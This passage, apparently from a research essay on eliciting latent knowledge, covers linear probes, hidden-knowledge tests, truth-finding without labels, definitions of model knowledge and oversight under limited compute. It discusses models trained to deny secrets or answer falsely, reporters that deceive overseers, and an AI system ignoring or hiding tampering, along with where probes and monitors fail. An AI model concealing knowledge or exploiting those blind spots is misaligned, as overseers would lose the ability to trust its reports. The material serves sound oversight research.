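| Probe with a hidden layer | black, white, empty | 1.3% |
| Linear probe | mine, yours, empty | 0.4% |

A linear probe therefore succeeds or fails on the same activations depending on which set of labels the experimenter uses. The two sets describe the same facts, since anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate one into the other.

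A linear probe can't read a disc's colour because colour is an exclusive-or, which the linear observer earlier couldn't compute either. Let m be 1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let s be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The disc is black when m × s = 1. A linear probe can read m, and perhaps s, but it can't multiply them. It can still tell which squares are empty. If half the squares are empty and the probe guesses the colour of the rest, it is wrong 25% of the time, which is the error rate Nanda and colleagues found.

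A hidden layer can do the multiplication, or an experimenter can do it by sorting the data. If she trains a linear probe only on positions where black is to move, "black" and "mine" become the same label, so the probe should do about as well on either. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), a separate study, supports the result. It reports up to 99.5% accuracy for linear probes with the new labels, and some success even on a single-layer network.

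The engineer could run into the same problem. Suppose a patch is faulty when exactly one of two functions reverses a list, because two reversals cancel out. If the model represents each reversal clearly, linear probes for "first function reverses" and "second function reverses" will succeed, but a linear probe for "faulty" will fail. If she tried only that last probe, she would wrongly conclude that the model's activations contained no useful information about these patches.

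An overseer who relies on probes also learns only about the properties she thinks to probe for. Nanda and colleagues found that the Othello network linearly represents which discs the last move flipped, an encoding they called unexpected. Probes for the colour of each square would not have revealed it.

### Whether models know more than their outputs show

Board positions are easy to label, and the Othello network had no way to state them. A language model can answer questions in words, so we can check whether its activations contain facts that its answers don't. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) designed a test for this in *Inside-Out*.

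They first needed a definition of knowledge. Asking a question once is unreliable, because the answer may depend on the phrasing or on chance. They instead defined knowledge relative to a scoring method, a procedure that gives each possible answer a number. For a given question,

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer).

The model knows the answer perfectly under that method if K = 1. An external score uses only the probabilities the model gives to its output, while an internal score may also use the activations. The model has hidden knowledge if some internal score gives a higher average K than every external score, by a margin large enough to rule out chance.

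One test question asks which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its model name with a BMW engine. The candidate answers were two correct ones, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four incorrect ones, making eight pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. Ranking the answers by the probability that the model, Gemma 2 9B, would generate them ordered 3 of the 8 pairs correctly, with "BMW" far ahead of every other answer. Adjusting for answer length reduced this to 2. Asking the model whether each answer was right, and ranking by the probability it gave to "True", ordered 5 correctly. A linear probe on the activations ordered all 8 correctly.

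The full study used three models and about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers from the model, added the correct one if it was missing, and had another language model mark them all. They trained the probe on separate questions, mostly ones whose answers they expected the model to know, so that the probe would learn to recognize knowledge the model had.

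The probe beat all three external scores in all 12 combinations of model and subject. Its advantage averaged 40% and ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. These figures are relative, so if the best external score ranked half the pairs correctly, a 57% advantage would mean that the probe ranked 78.5% correctly. In about 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

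The result is good evidence that one method of examining a model can miss facts that another finds. It is less clear how much of this information is hidden from an overseer. Gekhman and colleagues tested three external scores, while their definition covers all possible ones. The probe was also trained on about 2,000 labelled questions, while the external scores used no training, so part of its advantage may come from the training. Llama's gap was small mainly because asking the model to check answers worked much better than relying on the answers it would produce, so an overseer might get most of that information just by asking differently.

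Ranking well is also easier than giving the right answer. Suppose the engineer asks which of 200 lines causes a fault, and the probe ranks the correct line third. It has ordered 197 of 199 pairs correctly, so K is 99%, but the line it ranks first is wrong. When Gekhman and colleagues used the probe to choose among the 1,000 sampled answers, accuracy rose only from 21.2% to 23.7%. It would have reached 32.0% if the correct answer had always been among the candidates. The probe could identify many correct answers that the model never generated, but this is of limited help to an overseer who can't supply those answers as candidates.

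These models had no particular reason to conceal anything. Mallen and colleagues studied a closer analogue of dishonesty with "quirky" models, which they trained to give wrong answers in marked contexts. According to Dietz and colleagues, linear probes could recover the correct answers from the activations even when the models' outputs were wrong. This matters for oversight because the experimenters could train a probe where the model was truthful and use it where the model was not. But the experimenters had created the false behaviour themselves and could easily identify the truthful examples by the marker. A model that had never given truthful answers on some subject would provide no such examples.

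### Looking for truth without labels

If an overseer can't label the questions she cares about, she might look for a direction in the activations that behaves as truth should. An earlier paper by Burns and colleagues than the one on weak-to-strong generalization, *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, does this with pairs of opposite statements. For each patch, the engineer would give the model "this patch is faulty" and "this patch is sound", and train a probe to give them probabilities p⁺ and p⁻. The loss is

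(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is small if the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is small if the probe is confident that one of the statements is false, and it stops the probe from answering 50% every time. With p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while answering 50% to both gives a loss of 0.25.

The formula uses no labels, which makes the method attractive for the irreproducible patches. But the loss is zero both for a probe that gets every answer right and for one that gets every answer wrong, so the engineer needs at least a little outside knowledge to tell them apart. More seriously, any property that holds of exactly one statement in each pair can also bring the loss to zero. For example, the probe could track whether a typical reviewer would agree with the statement, or it could call every long patch faulty and every short one sound.

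Levinstein and Herrmann tested this method and a supervised truth probe, and found that both failed to generalize in basic ways. They also argued that the difficulty is partly conceptual, because even if language models have beliefs, a probe that separates true from false sentences in the data may be tracking something else that coincides with truth there. This objection applies whatever loss the probe is trained with. More varied data can rule out some alternatives, such as the length of the patch, but not a property that agrees with truth on every case the overseer can collect.

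### Decoders that answer in words

An overseer has to train a separate linear probe for each question. LatentQA, which Pan and colleagues introduced in 2024, and the activation oracles of Karvonen and colleagues (2026) are meant to remove this limit. As Dietz and colleagues describe them, both methods train a decoder to interpret another model's activations. The overseer can then ask the decoder questions and get answers in ordinary language.

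Such a decoder is itself a language model, so it is hard to know whether its answer comes from the activations or from its own knowledge. Suppose the engineer gives it the activations for an irreproducible patch and it outputs, "This will fail if two messages arrive in the wrong order." The model that produced the activations may have computed this. But the activations may only show that the patch changes a message queue, and the decoder could have inferred the rest from what it learned about software in training. An overly powerful probe has the same problem, but the decoder's answer is more persuasive because it is a fluent explanation.

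She can measure how often the decoder would be right by guessing. If the decoder names the right fault in 60 of 100 test patches, and another model with similar training names it in 55 after reading only the code, she has little reason to think the activations helped much. She could also give the decoder activations from a model that lacks the information. Cywiński and colleagues ran this kind of control when they used clues from activations to recover planted secrets, and most kinds of clue stopped helping in the control. Invented facts, such as the biases in the audit by Dietz and colleagues, make the test cleaner because the decoder can't have learned them elsewhere.

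Dietz and colleagues also compared their trained reviewer, which is part of the model itself, with linear probes. Both classified responses by Qwen3-14B as acceptable or unacceptable, on 720 examples across nine topics.

| Method | Topics used in training | Withheld topics |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 88.2% | 81.0% |
| Trained reviewer | 93.9% | 90.6% |

They concluded that the reviewer had learned a more general way to extract latent knowledge. This may be right, but the reviewer could also reread the response and reason about it, while the probe received only a summary of the activations at one layer. The extra 9.6 points on withheld topics could therefore come from reading more or from working out more. The probe's 81.0% is lower, but a linear probe has much less scope to compute an answer that it can't simply read.

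Two of their suggestions for future work would help distinguish reading the model's internal state from guessing based on its text. One is to delete the response before the reviewer starts, so that the reviewer has to report the model's intentions from its internal state. The other is to train the reviewer to detect responses that the model didn't produce. A reviewer that relied only on the text would have trouble with both tasks.

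### When the probe fails, and when it succeeds

If a probe for faults fails, the engineer can't conclude that the model lacks the information. It may be at another layer, in a non-linear form, or readable only by a probe for a different question, as with "mine" and "yours". Almudévar and Ortega note that, by the data processing inequality, a layer's output can't contain more information about the task than its input. So when a fact becomes easier to read further into a network, the network has changed how the fact is represented. A finding that information is "inaccessible to a linear probe at layer 20" is therefore mostly about the information's format.

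A successful probe also needs careful interpretation because a probe can find a property in activations that training never shaped to represent it, as Voita and Titov's scrambled network shows. Even a property that the model did learn to represent may have no effect on the model's behavior.

A lack of labels is the more basic obstacle. The linear probes that Nanda and colleagues trained needed around 100,000 labeled examples, which were easy to produce because a short program can reconstruct the board from the moves. The engineer has 300 quick patches, only 30 of them faulty. She could make more examples by planting faults, but she has no labels for the irreproducible patches and must hope that a direction learned from the others has the same meaning there.

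Keeping the probe simple helps with this only up to a point. A linear probe is too small to simulate the engineer by itself, but a model that has read many code reviews may already represent what a reviewer would say, and a linear probe can read that as easily as it can read the truth. Suppose the engineer trains two probes at different layers, and both are right about every quick patch she withheld. On the 300 irreproducible patches, one flags 30 and the other flags 4. Perhaps the first reads which patches are faulty and the second reads which ones look faulty to a reviewer, or perhaps the first is responding to something unrelated that was common among the quick faults. She would need correct labels for the 300 patches to find out, and nobody can produce them.

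## Knowledge a model holds and answers it could merely compute

The rules of chess determine whether White can force a win from the opening position, but nobody knows the answer, because working it out would take far too long. Similarly, a model can hold the axioms of a theory without holding every theorem that follows from them. Deriving one theorem might take it a moment, another a month, and a third longer than anyone could wait.

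*From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) mentions an extreme case of computing an answer. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that roughly 10,000 agents had produced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, after 88 hours and about 130 billion tokens of output. It would be odd to say that the model already knew this proof when the agents started. Yet we would normally say that a model knows 7 × 8 = 56, even though it has to calculate a little before answering.

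To judge a reporter fairly, an overseer needs some distinction between knowledge a model holds and answers it could merely compute. For example, suppose a patch is faulty when exactly one of two functions reverses a list. The model clearly represents that the first function does this and that the second doesn't, but it has never combined the two facts. A reporter that fails to mention the fault is then not withholding anything the model knows, even though an engineer could get the answer from the model's activations with one extra step.

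### Facts that lower the model's loss

ARC needed a working notion of knowledge because a critic of a training strategy has to argue that the model knew a better answer than its reporter gave. ARC's informal conditions for knowledge include a feature inside the model that is correlated with the fact and causes the model to get a lower loss. In Christiano's later version, a model knows the value of X only when it behaves differently depending on X in order to get a lower loss.

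The SmartVault's predictor meets these conditions when it predicts tampering with the camera. Without the feature that tracks tampering, it would predict an empty pedestal while the tampered camera showed a diamond, so its loss would rise. A faulty pump next door might also shake the camera very slightly and leave a trace in the activations. If no prediction depends on that trace, the conditions give us no reason to say that the predictor knows about the pump.

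ARC did not offer these as necessary conditions, so a critic can't use them to show that a model lacks a fact. Christiano and colleagues didn't expect to have a formal definition until they solved the problem, and left the final decision to human judgement until then. They found this unsatisfying, but thought it did little harm because the approaches they had examined failed even in cases where the model obviously knew. Christiano added that the vagueness is a bigger problem for anyone trying to prove that eliciting knowledge is impossible, since those arguments often involve cases where it isn't clear whether the model knows.

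It can also be unclear when the model acquired the knowledge. Christiano and colleagues describe a predictor that works out what kinds of object a scene contains and then trains a small model to simulate them quickly. Another predictor might use a scratchpad to run an algorithm that builds up further knowledge. In both cases, the new knowledge lowers the loss, but it didn't exist before the predictor started work on that input. A claim that a model "holds" a fact should therefore specify whether the model has it before such a computation or only afterwards.

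Even when a fact affects the forecast, expressing it in human terms may take new computation. ARC illustrated this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to their neighbours. The predictor tracks every cell. The people in the example see only the total number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 block, and think in terms of objects, such as a "D" that moves diagonally. To report where a D is, a direct translator has to search the cells for the matching pattern, which takes time proportional to the number of cells in the pattern. The predictor may never have computed "there is a D here", even though its forecast depends on every cell in the D. The search could count as translation or as further reasoning, and ARC's conditions don't determine which.

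Christiano hoped that defining knowledge by use would at least limit this work. If the reporter covers only facts that the predictor uses, it may not need to be much more complex than the relevant part of the predictor, plus some extra complexity for the human's own concepts. The reporter could still become arbitrarily large. For example, if it always needs 0.1% of the predictor's complexity, it grows with the predictor.

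### What a short, fast program could extract

Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, worried that under ARC's worst-case approach the correct translation could be arbitrarily hard to compute, so no practical method could be sure of finding it. He described three levels of knowledge, ordered from most to least demanding for a reporter.

At level 3, the predictor knows anything that we could infer from its internal state. If it knows how someone has set up a line of dominoes, the reporter must know how they will fall. The reporter would then know far more than the predictor. Demski did not consider this dangerous, since overseers worry about the reporter knowing too little. But meeting the definition would require simulations of unlimited detail, which he took as a sign that the definition is too strong.

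At level 2, you know something if a computationally close version of you could report it. Demski imagined a book that explains SuperSort, a fictional sorting algorithm faster than any real one. Someone who owns the book can look up the algorithm when asked to speed up a program, so in a practical sense they know how to write it. Someone with an encrypted copy has the same information but would have to find another way to speed up the program.

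He made this more precise with a definition he called L-knowledge. Consider a program that takes a full record of the predictor's computation and outputs two bits. The first bit indicates whether the program can determine X in this situation, and the second gives the value of X. Let K be the program's length and T its running time. The predictor has L-knowledge of X in a situation if there is such a program with

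K + log T < L

whose first bit is "yes" in that situation, and which is right whenever it gives an answer.

The program must be able to decline to answer because a predictor may know a fact only some of the time. For example, it might know where the diamond is in daylight but not in the dark. If the program had to answer every time, the predictor would not count as knowing the location even in daylight. But requiring a correct answer only in the situation at hand would be far too weak, because for any yes-or-no question, either a very short program that always outputs "yes" or one that always outputs "no" would be correct.

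Demski noticed that a similar trick still works. A program can contain a description of one situation, give the correct answer there, and decline everywhere else. The only drawback is the length of the description. If the engineer considers just her 1,000 patches, identifying one takes about 10 bits, so almost any useful value of L would also admit programs that recite the answer. If the program has to be right about every patch that anyone might write, recognizing this one exactly could take thousands of bits, and a small L would exclude the program. So she would have to specify the range of possible situations as well as L. One commenter worried that there may be no suitable L for programs of realistic size.

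The logarithm also means that the definition allows very long running times. With base-2 logarithms, a 100-bit program that runs for a million steps has a total of about 120. If L is 150, a program of that length may run for up to 2⁵⁰ steps, about a quadrillion. A short program that starts from the model's axioms and searches for a proof could therefore qualify, and the model would count as knowing theorems it had never come close to deriving.

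The definition is also too strict in one respect. It excludes a program that is right 95% of the time, although many things we ordinarily call knowledge are no more reliable than that. Demski suggested a version that requires only a given percentage of right answers, but did not develop it.

He was more concerned about missing real knowledge than about including too much, and described two ways a system might fail its owner. In one, the SmartVault uses a fact that people lack. For example, it secretly launches itself into space with the diamond, and the sensors show nothing wrong until someone goes inside and finds an empty building. In the other, a burglar fools the sensors, and the system understands what is happening but ignores it because its reward doesn't change. L-knowledge explains what it means to complain that this second system could have taken the burglary into account: a similar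 version of it would have done so.

For the case in which a system uses its knowledge against people, Demski conjectured that planning-knowledge implies L-knowledge for some fairly low L. A system has planning-knowledge of X if its plans depend on X in an important way, so that it would have acted differently, presumably to achieve similar ends, if X had been different. If the conjecture is true, an overseer who could extract everything with a low L would also learn every fact that is important to the system's plans. The conjecture is plausible for a system that records X in one place and consults it when planning. It is less plausible for a system that responds to X through thousands of small habits, each useful in only a few situations, because a program that combined them all might be very long. Demski acknowledged that even if a short program exists, finding it may be intractable.

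Level 1 is meant to help with that problem by requiring the predictor to know what it knows. Demski's example is a person who believes that water is made of tiny demons but whose predictions all agree with ordinary chemistry. A slightly different version of this person could correctly answer questions about hydrogen and oxygen, but the person may not realize this. Demski argued that deception requires level 1, because you can deceive someone only if you know that you could have told them the truth. Overseers might therefore be able to eliminate deception without solving the harder levels, though Demski had no idea how to formalize level 1.

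Christiano replied that a model knows a fact only if it uses it. He thought this definition demanded less of a reporter than level 2, since a short program might extract facts that the model never uses. He also thought that neither his definition nor level 1 included the other, because a model's behaviour can depend on an estimate of X without the model having introspective knowledge of this. He agreed that his definition was not well defined, and called this the main way in which ARC's problem was not well defined.

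The two definitions suit different purposes. In the patch with two list-reversing functions, a very short program can read both features and compare them, so the model has L-knowledge of the fault. If nothing the model does depends on the comparison, it doesn't know about the fault under Christiano's definition. Demski's definition is better for an engineer who just wants to find the fault, because it includes answers she could get with little computation. Christiano's is better if she wants to know whether the reporter deceived her, because the model can't have concealed a conclusion it never drew.

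### Extracting a secret from a machine

Since the 1980s, cryptographers have studied proofs of knowledge, in which one machine convinces another that it knows a secret. They define what a machine knows as whatever an efficient algorithm, called the extractor, can obtain by running the machine. A protocol by Claus Schnorr shows how this works, here with small numbers in place of the enormous ones used in practice.

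The secret is the number x for which 2ˣ leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 23. Here x is 7, because 2⁷ = 128 = 5 × 23 + 13. To prove that it knows x without revealing it, the machine picks a random number r and sends the remainder of 2ʳ when divided by 23. The verifier replies with a random challenge c. The machine then sends s, the remainder of r + cx when divided by 11, and the verifier checks that 2ˢ and 2ʳ × 13ᶜ leave the same remainder when divided by 23. Because r is random, a single value of s reveals nothing about x.

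Unlike the verifier, the extractor can return the machine to an earlier state. Suppose r is 4. The extractor sends the challenge 3 and gets back 3, the remainder when 4 + 3 × 7 = 25 is divided by 11. It then rewinds the machine to just before the challenge, sends 5 instead, and gets back 6, the remainder for 4 + 5 × 7 = 39. The replies differ by 3 and the challenges by 2, so 2x must leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 11, which gives x = 7. Any machine that can answer two different challenges after the same opening message therefore knows x in this sense. An overseer with a copy of a model can rewind it in the same way, but a user who can only talk to it cannot.

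This definition avoids the trick that defeats L-knowledge. Cryptographers fix the extractor in advance, and it must work for every successful machine and every secret, so it can't have one answer built in. However, a machine can meet the definition without having stored x, by quickly recalculating it from other numbers each time.

The protocol has two features that most questions about trained models lack. First, anyone can check the extracted number by calculating 2⁷, whereas nobody can check an extractor that outputs "fault" for an irreproducible patch. Second, there is a proof that a machine that answers the challenges must know x. No such proof shows that a model that correctly predicts corrupted records must know about the fault that corrupted them, since it might have learned the pattern of corruption without learning the cause.

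### Knowledge within a work budget

Sunehag makes the amount of work part of the definition. Write w(λ) for the least work a system needs to reach a required level of performance on a task, starting from its present state and with at most λ symbols of additional input. The system knows how to reach that level if

w(λ) ≤ b,

where b is the work budget. There is no separate category of things that it could merely compute, because these are just the tasks for which w(λ) is above the budget.

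In one of Sunehag's examples, two systems have the same information but differ in what they know. Each cell in a row contains 0 or 1, and at every step it becomes the exclusive-or of its own value and that of the cell to its right. To find one cell's value after 1,024 steps, a system that simulates every step has to update 524,800 cells. However, after two steps the middle of three neighbouring cells has entered the sum twice and cancelled out, and the same happens whenever the number of steps doubles. After 1,024 steps, the value is therefore the exclusive-or of the cell's starting value and that of the cell 1,024 places to its right. A system that has stored this shortcut needs to read only about a thousand cells. The starting row and the update rule determine the answer for both systems, but with a budget of 10,000 operations, only the one with the shortcut knows it. The simulator could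 compute it only with a larger budget.

The limit on additional input keeps a hint from being counted as knowledge. If the engineer tells the model which function contains the fault, the model may find the fault within a budget that would otherwise have been too small. Sunehag calls this assistance. To attribute the improvement to learning instead, she would have to hold the input limit fixed and compare two states of the model that differ only in what it has retained from earlier work.

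She also has to decide what counts as the model. People sometimes mean the trained weights alone, and sometimes a workflow in which a controller program requests drafts, tests them and tries again. A workflow that finds a fault on its fortieth attempt may know how to find it within forty attempts, even though the weights alone don't know how to find it in one.

This definition is clear except for how to set b. It also concerns what a system can produce, so the engineer can't use it to determine whether a fact is already present in the activations or whether the model is acting on that fact.

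### Information, format and use

Neuroscientists and philosophers have long argued about when an internal state represents something. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) reviews these debates together with those in computer science, and distinguishes four questions: whether the state carries information about something, whether that information is useful for the system's goals, whether it is in a format the system could use, and whether the system uses it.

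Information can be useful, easy to decode, or able to affect behavior without being all three. The signals that leave the retina contain useful information about which object a person is looking at, but the brain has to process them heavily before a simple decoder could identify the object. A rat in a maze might have a perfectly readable record of the texture of the walls but no use for it, unless it is looking for somewhere to climb out. A state may also hold useful, readable information without affecting what the animal does.

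Baker and colleagues group these questions into three conceptions of representation. The broadest counts any state that carries information as a representation, so your heart rate represents your excitement. A narrower conception requires the information to be useful or in a usable format, which researchers usually test with a linear probe. The third requires the system to use the state. The review does not rank them. A researcher needs to show that the network uses a state when explaining a decision, but not when asking what a layer could be good for.

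The cognitive scientist David Kirsh argued in 1990 that whether information is explicit depends on how quickly a system can use it, rather than on how it looks to an outsider. For example, the numeral 8,051 makes explicit that the number is odd, since anyone can see this from the last digit, no matter how long the numeral is. The factors 83 and 97 are not explicit, although the numeral determines them just as completely. On this view, a theorem that takes a long proof is not explicit in the axioms, and explicitness is a matter of degree.

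Whether information is usable also depends on the user. Baker and colleagues point out that a person's brain contains the specialized decoder that the retina's signals need. One could say that the retina represents objects for that person but not for an outside observer with less computing power. A model's later layers may likewise use information in a format that the engineer's probe can't decode, or the probe may read information that the later layers ignore.

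If representation is just correlation, no representation can be mistaken. Suppose a brain region responds identically to faces and to electrical outlets that look like faces. Going by correlation alone, it correctly represents "a face or something like a face". We can call its response to an outlet a mistake only if we assume that its task is to recognize people. Suppose the engineer finds a feature that is active for faulty patches and also for sound patches with strange formatting. She needs a similar assumption to decide whether it is a fault detector that sometimes errs or an accurate detector of something else.

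### Tacit knowledge

Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, looks for something between a fact a system has written down and one its behaviour merely happens to fit. An expert system may contain the sentence "Paris is the capital of France" and look it up when asked. A neural network has no such list of sentences, but matching behaviour is weak evidence of what it has learned. If a network correctly sorts cats from dogs, its behaviour fits the rule that cats have pointed ears, but it may fit the rule that cats have slit pupils equally well.

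In 1990, the philosopher Martin Davies proposed an intermediate category that he called tacit knowledge. Budding illustrates his conditions for it with a small network that names the city where a tourist attraction stands. The network's inputs and outputs must have meaning, as sentences do. A single internal cause must produce the answer "Paris" to all the questions about the Eiffel Tower, rather than a separate cause for each. Those questions must also share a property that leads the network to process them in the same way.

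Davies thought that neural networks with distributed representations fail the last condition. The pattern of activity for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" differs from the pattern in "a cup of coffee", so there may be no property that all inputs about coffee share. Budding relaxes the condition. Language models convert words into lists of numbers that are close together when the words have similar meanings, and she argues that this closeness is enough for the model to process those words along similar paths. She acknowledges that it is hard to confirm that the paths are the same.

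Her main evidence comes from work by Meng and colleagues in 2022. They corrupted a language model's activations until it no longer completed a sentence about the Eiffel Tower correctly, then restored the activations piece by piece. The ones that brought the right answer back were largely in the middle layers. The researchers then edited the weights there to insert a false location, and the model also gave that location when they rephrased the question. When the false location was Berlin, the model described passing the Brandenburg Gate on the way to the tower.

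This is relevant to the problem of axioms and theorems because nobody inserted the sentence about the Brandenburg Gate. The model combined the new location with other things it had learned. If it had memorized every sentence about the tower separately, changing one should have left the others unchanged. But the edit is weaker evidence about where the model stored the original fact, because a strong enough signal for "Berlin" might override "Paris" wherever "Paris" was stored. The restoration experiment helps address this weakness, and Budding describes the evidence as a whole as preliminary.

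The engineer could apply the same idea to a patch. Suppose the model reviews the patch, predicts some test results and estimates the risk of an outage. If changing one internal state alters all three outputs as a fault would, the model has something like tacit knowledge of the fault. If each output depends on different clues, the model may only behave as though it had concluded that the patch is faulty.

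### Changing activations and watching the output

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) condenses three criteria from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for when activations represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, which a probe can test. The model must use that information, so its performance should get worse if an experimenter removes it. The activations must also be able to misrepresent the property. To test this, the experimenter copies the relevant activations from an input that has the property into a run on an input that lacks it, and checks whether the model then treats the second input as having it.

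Li and colleagues ran a test of this kind on their Othello network. They picked a disc, adjusted the activations until their probe classified it as the opposite colour, and let the network finish its calculation. They then compared its top predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board, counting each missing or illegal move as an error. Measured against the altered board, the network's predictions averaged 2.68 errors without the adjustment and 0.12 with it. On boards that no legal game could produce, the average fell from 2.59 errors to 0.06. The network could not have been recalling similar games for those boards, so this is strong evidence that it calculates its moves from the representation the probe found.

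Such results are harder to get for brains, where an experimenter usually disturbs a whole region at once. In a neural network, she can change any number exactly and repeat the experiment as often as she likes. But Baker and colleagues point out that showing a state has an effect, however precisely, is not enough to determine its content. Researchers have known for decades that part of a frog's brain responds to small, dark, moving spots and triggers the frog's attempt to catch prey, but they still disagree about what it represents.

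Suppose the model flags 24 of the 30 faulty quick patches. The engineer removes the direction in its activations that her probe uses to detect "faulty", and the model now flags only 9. When she instead removes a random direction of the same size as a control, the model still flags 23. She can conclude that the model relies on the first direction. But neither this test nor the probe can rule out that the direction tracks a reviewer's opinion rather than actual faults. To rule that out, she needs patches that reviewers misjudged and whose true status she knows. She can repeat the intervention on the irreproducible patches without labels, but it will show only that the model's verdict depends on the direction there too.

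A negative result is also hard to interpret. The model might store the same information in two places, so that removing one copy changes nothing, or it might hold the information for later use. Baker and colleagues give the example of working memory, which can hold information that never affects behaviour because the occasion to use it never arises. An experimenter who looks only at the next output would miss such information.

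An effect on the output also does not show that the model needed the information. Sunehag notes that replacing a stored component can change a particular run even if the system could have reached the same result by another route with no more work. But if a component lowers the minimum work a task requires, at least one successful run must depend on it. So to show that a model's stored knowledge makes an answer available within a budget, an experimenter should check that the model can get the answer within that budget with the knowledge but not without it.

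### Facts a model uses but can't put into words

A model may pass every test of whether it uses a fact and still be unable to report it. Fluent speakers follow grammatical rules that most of them could not state, and philosophers introduced the concept of tacit knowledge for cases like this. The models that Cywiński and colleagues trained to deny their secrets looked similar from the outside, because they also used facts they did not report. Unlike these models, a speaker who cannot state a rule isn't concealing it, and Demski's level 1 is meant to capture this difference.

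An overseer could look for it by extending the causal test to the model's own descriptions. She would change an internal state, ask the model what it is taking into account, and see whether its answer and behaviour both change. If they do, the model can probably put that state into words, although she should check that the new answer describes the change and isn't just an effect of disturbing the model. If only the behaviour changes, the model may be unable to describe the state, or training may have taught it not to. She could then train it to describe states whose contents she knows and test it on others. As with the reporters for the patches, the fewer examples the model needs, the less the training is likely to have taught it.

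## How each verdict changes with the overseer, compute and tools

An overseer can change a model's internal state and watch the result only if the developer gives her access to that state. If the developer withdraws access, she can no longer apply some of the criteria, even though the model hasn't changed. Each verdict therefore holds for one overseer with one compute budget and one set of tools. The table shows what usually happens when one of these improves and the other two stay the same.

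| Criterion | More able overseer | More compute | New tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking | More claims pass | More claims pass, up to a limit | Claims beyond that limit may pass |
| Amplified judgment | More claims pass | More pass if the assistants get it, but fewer may pass if the model gets it | More pass, especially with access to the model's internals |
| Trained reporting | More labels, including harder ones | Training may find an honest reporter or a better simulator | Labels for questions that had none |
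| Usable information | Can rise or fall | Can rise or fall | Can rise or fall |
| Probing | No direct effect | A larger probe succeeds more often, but its success means less | No verdict without access to activations |
| Use | Better evidence, same fact | Same fact, unless the model gets the compute | Better evidence, same fact |

Whether the model relies on a fact when it approves a patch doesn't depend on the overseer. A better experimenter may discover that an earlier verdict about use was wrong, but her skill doesn't change the correct verdict. It doesn't change the activations either, although it may help her choose a better question for a probe, such as asking about "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white".

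Usable information can fall as the overseer improves, just as it can with a larger V. A new debugger can also reduce it. If the debugger finds the fault, the model's report adds nothing to what the overseer already knows.

Under amplified judgment, the assistants have to match whatever the model believes, so giving them more computing time helps them, while giving the model more raises the standard they must meet. Access to the model's internals helps only in the practical version of universality, where the assistants may use the model itself as a hint.

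### Whose compute

The model uses compute to answer, the overseer to evaluate the answer, and the developer to train the model or a reporter. The criteria differ in how these uses are counted.

Suppose the model searches for failing tests for the 40 faulty slow patches. The engineer can run the tests in 40 hours whether the search took a minute or a year, so the checking criterion counts only her time. If she wants to know whether the model had found the faults before the search, a long search is evidence that it hadn't.

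Trained reporting depends mostly on training compute. A method that doubled the training compute would exceed ARC's compute budget even if the finished reporter answered instantly. V-information counts only the time it takes to run the observer's rule, while practical estimates of epiplexity also count training. We therefore can't evaluate a claim that some fact "becomes accessible with ten times the compute" until we know who gets the compute.

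### From 600 hours to 8,600

The engineer checks the quick patches first and then the slow ones, so the effect of a larger budget is easy to calculate.

| Budget | Patches settled | Faults found | Faults remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 hours | 300 | 30 | 70 |
| 2,600 hours | 400 | about 40 | about 60 |
| 8,600 hours | 700 | 70 | 30 |
| 86,000 hours | 700 | 70 | 30 |

The extra 8,000 hours let the overseer check 400 more patches. These hours are much less productive than the first 600 hours, because finding a fault takes an average of 20 hours among the quick patches and 200 among the slow ones. Time beyond 8,600 hours doesn't help, because the 300 irreproducible patches can't be checked at any budget.

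The table also assumes that the engineer's last hour is as good as her first. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a guard program that refers risky actions to a human reviewer who tires as the workload grows. The guard lets dangerous actions through if it refers too few, but if it refers too many, the reviewer starts approving them without checking properly, so referring everything is worse than referring some smaller share. This result follows from the model's assumption about fatigue and isn't a finding about real people, but 8,600 hours is over four years of full-time work, so an engineer might well tire.

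### What the extra labels do for training

With 8,600 hours, the engineer also has 700 labels instead of 300, and 40 of the 70 faults take more than two hours of work to find. She can train a reporter on the quick patches and half of the slow ones, then test it on the other 200 slow ones. These will contain about 20 faults, and a reporter that only predicts what she would find in two hours will miss them all. Such a reporter had a 34% chance of passing when she could test only ten slow patches, but now has practically no chance. She still can't use the extra labels to detect a reporter that predicts what she would find given unlimited time.

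Labels can also teach an overseer which of a weak judge's answers to trust. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to predict from a weak model's activations whether the model's answer was right. They trained the network on one set of labelled multiple-choice questions and applied it to other sets without using their labels. They then trained a stronger model on only the answers the network rated most likely to be right. In one pairing, the weak model was right 43.1% of the time and the stronger model 73.8% before this training. The stronger model's accuracy rose to 74.7% when it was trained on randomly chosen answers from the weak model, 80.9% with the filtered answers and 81.2% with true labels.

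This is encouraging for an engineer who can label only some of her patches. However, the filter became less reliable when the task format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles. The irreproducible patches have the same format as the others, but the model may make different kinds of mistakes on them. Uzunoğlu and colleagues could measure how well the filter worked on the new questions because they had the answers. The engineer can't do this for the irreproducible patches because she has no labels for them.

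### What new logging tools could do for the last 300

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, distinguish two reasons why a person may misjudge what an AI system did: she may not have observed everything that happened, or she may have observed it without understanding it. They cite an early experiment in which evaluators watched a video of a simulated robot hand and sometimes thought it was grasping a ball when the hand was only in front of it. A second camera would probably have helped more than extra time with the same video. Someone who can see every line of a proof but can't tell whether it is correct has the second problem.

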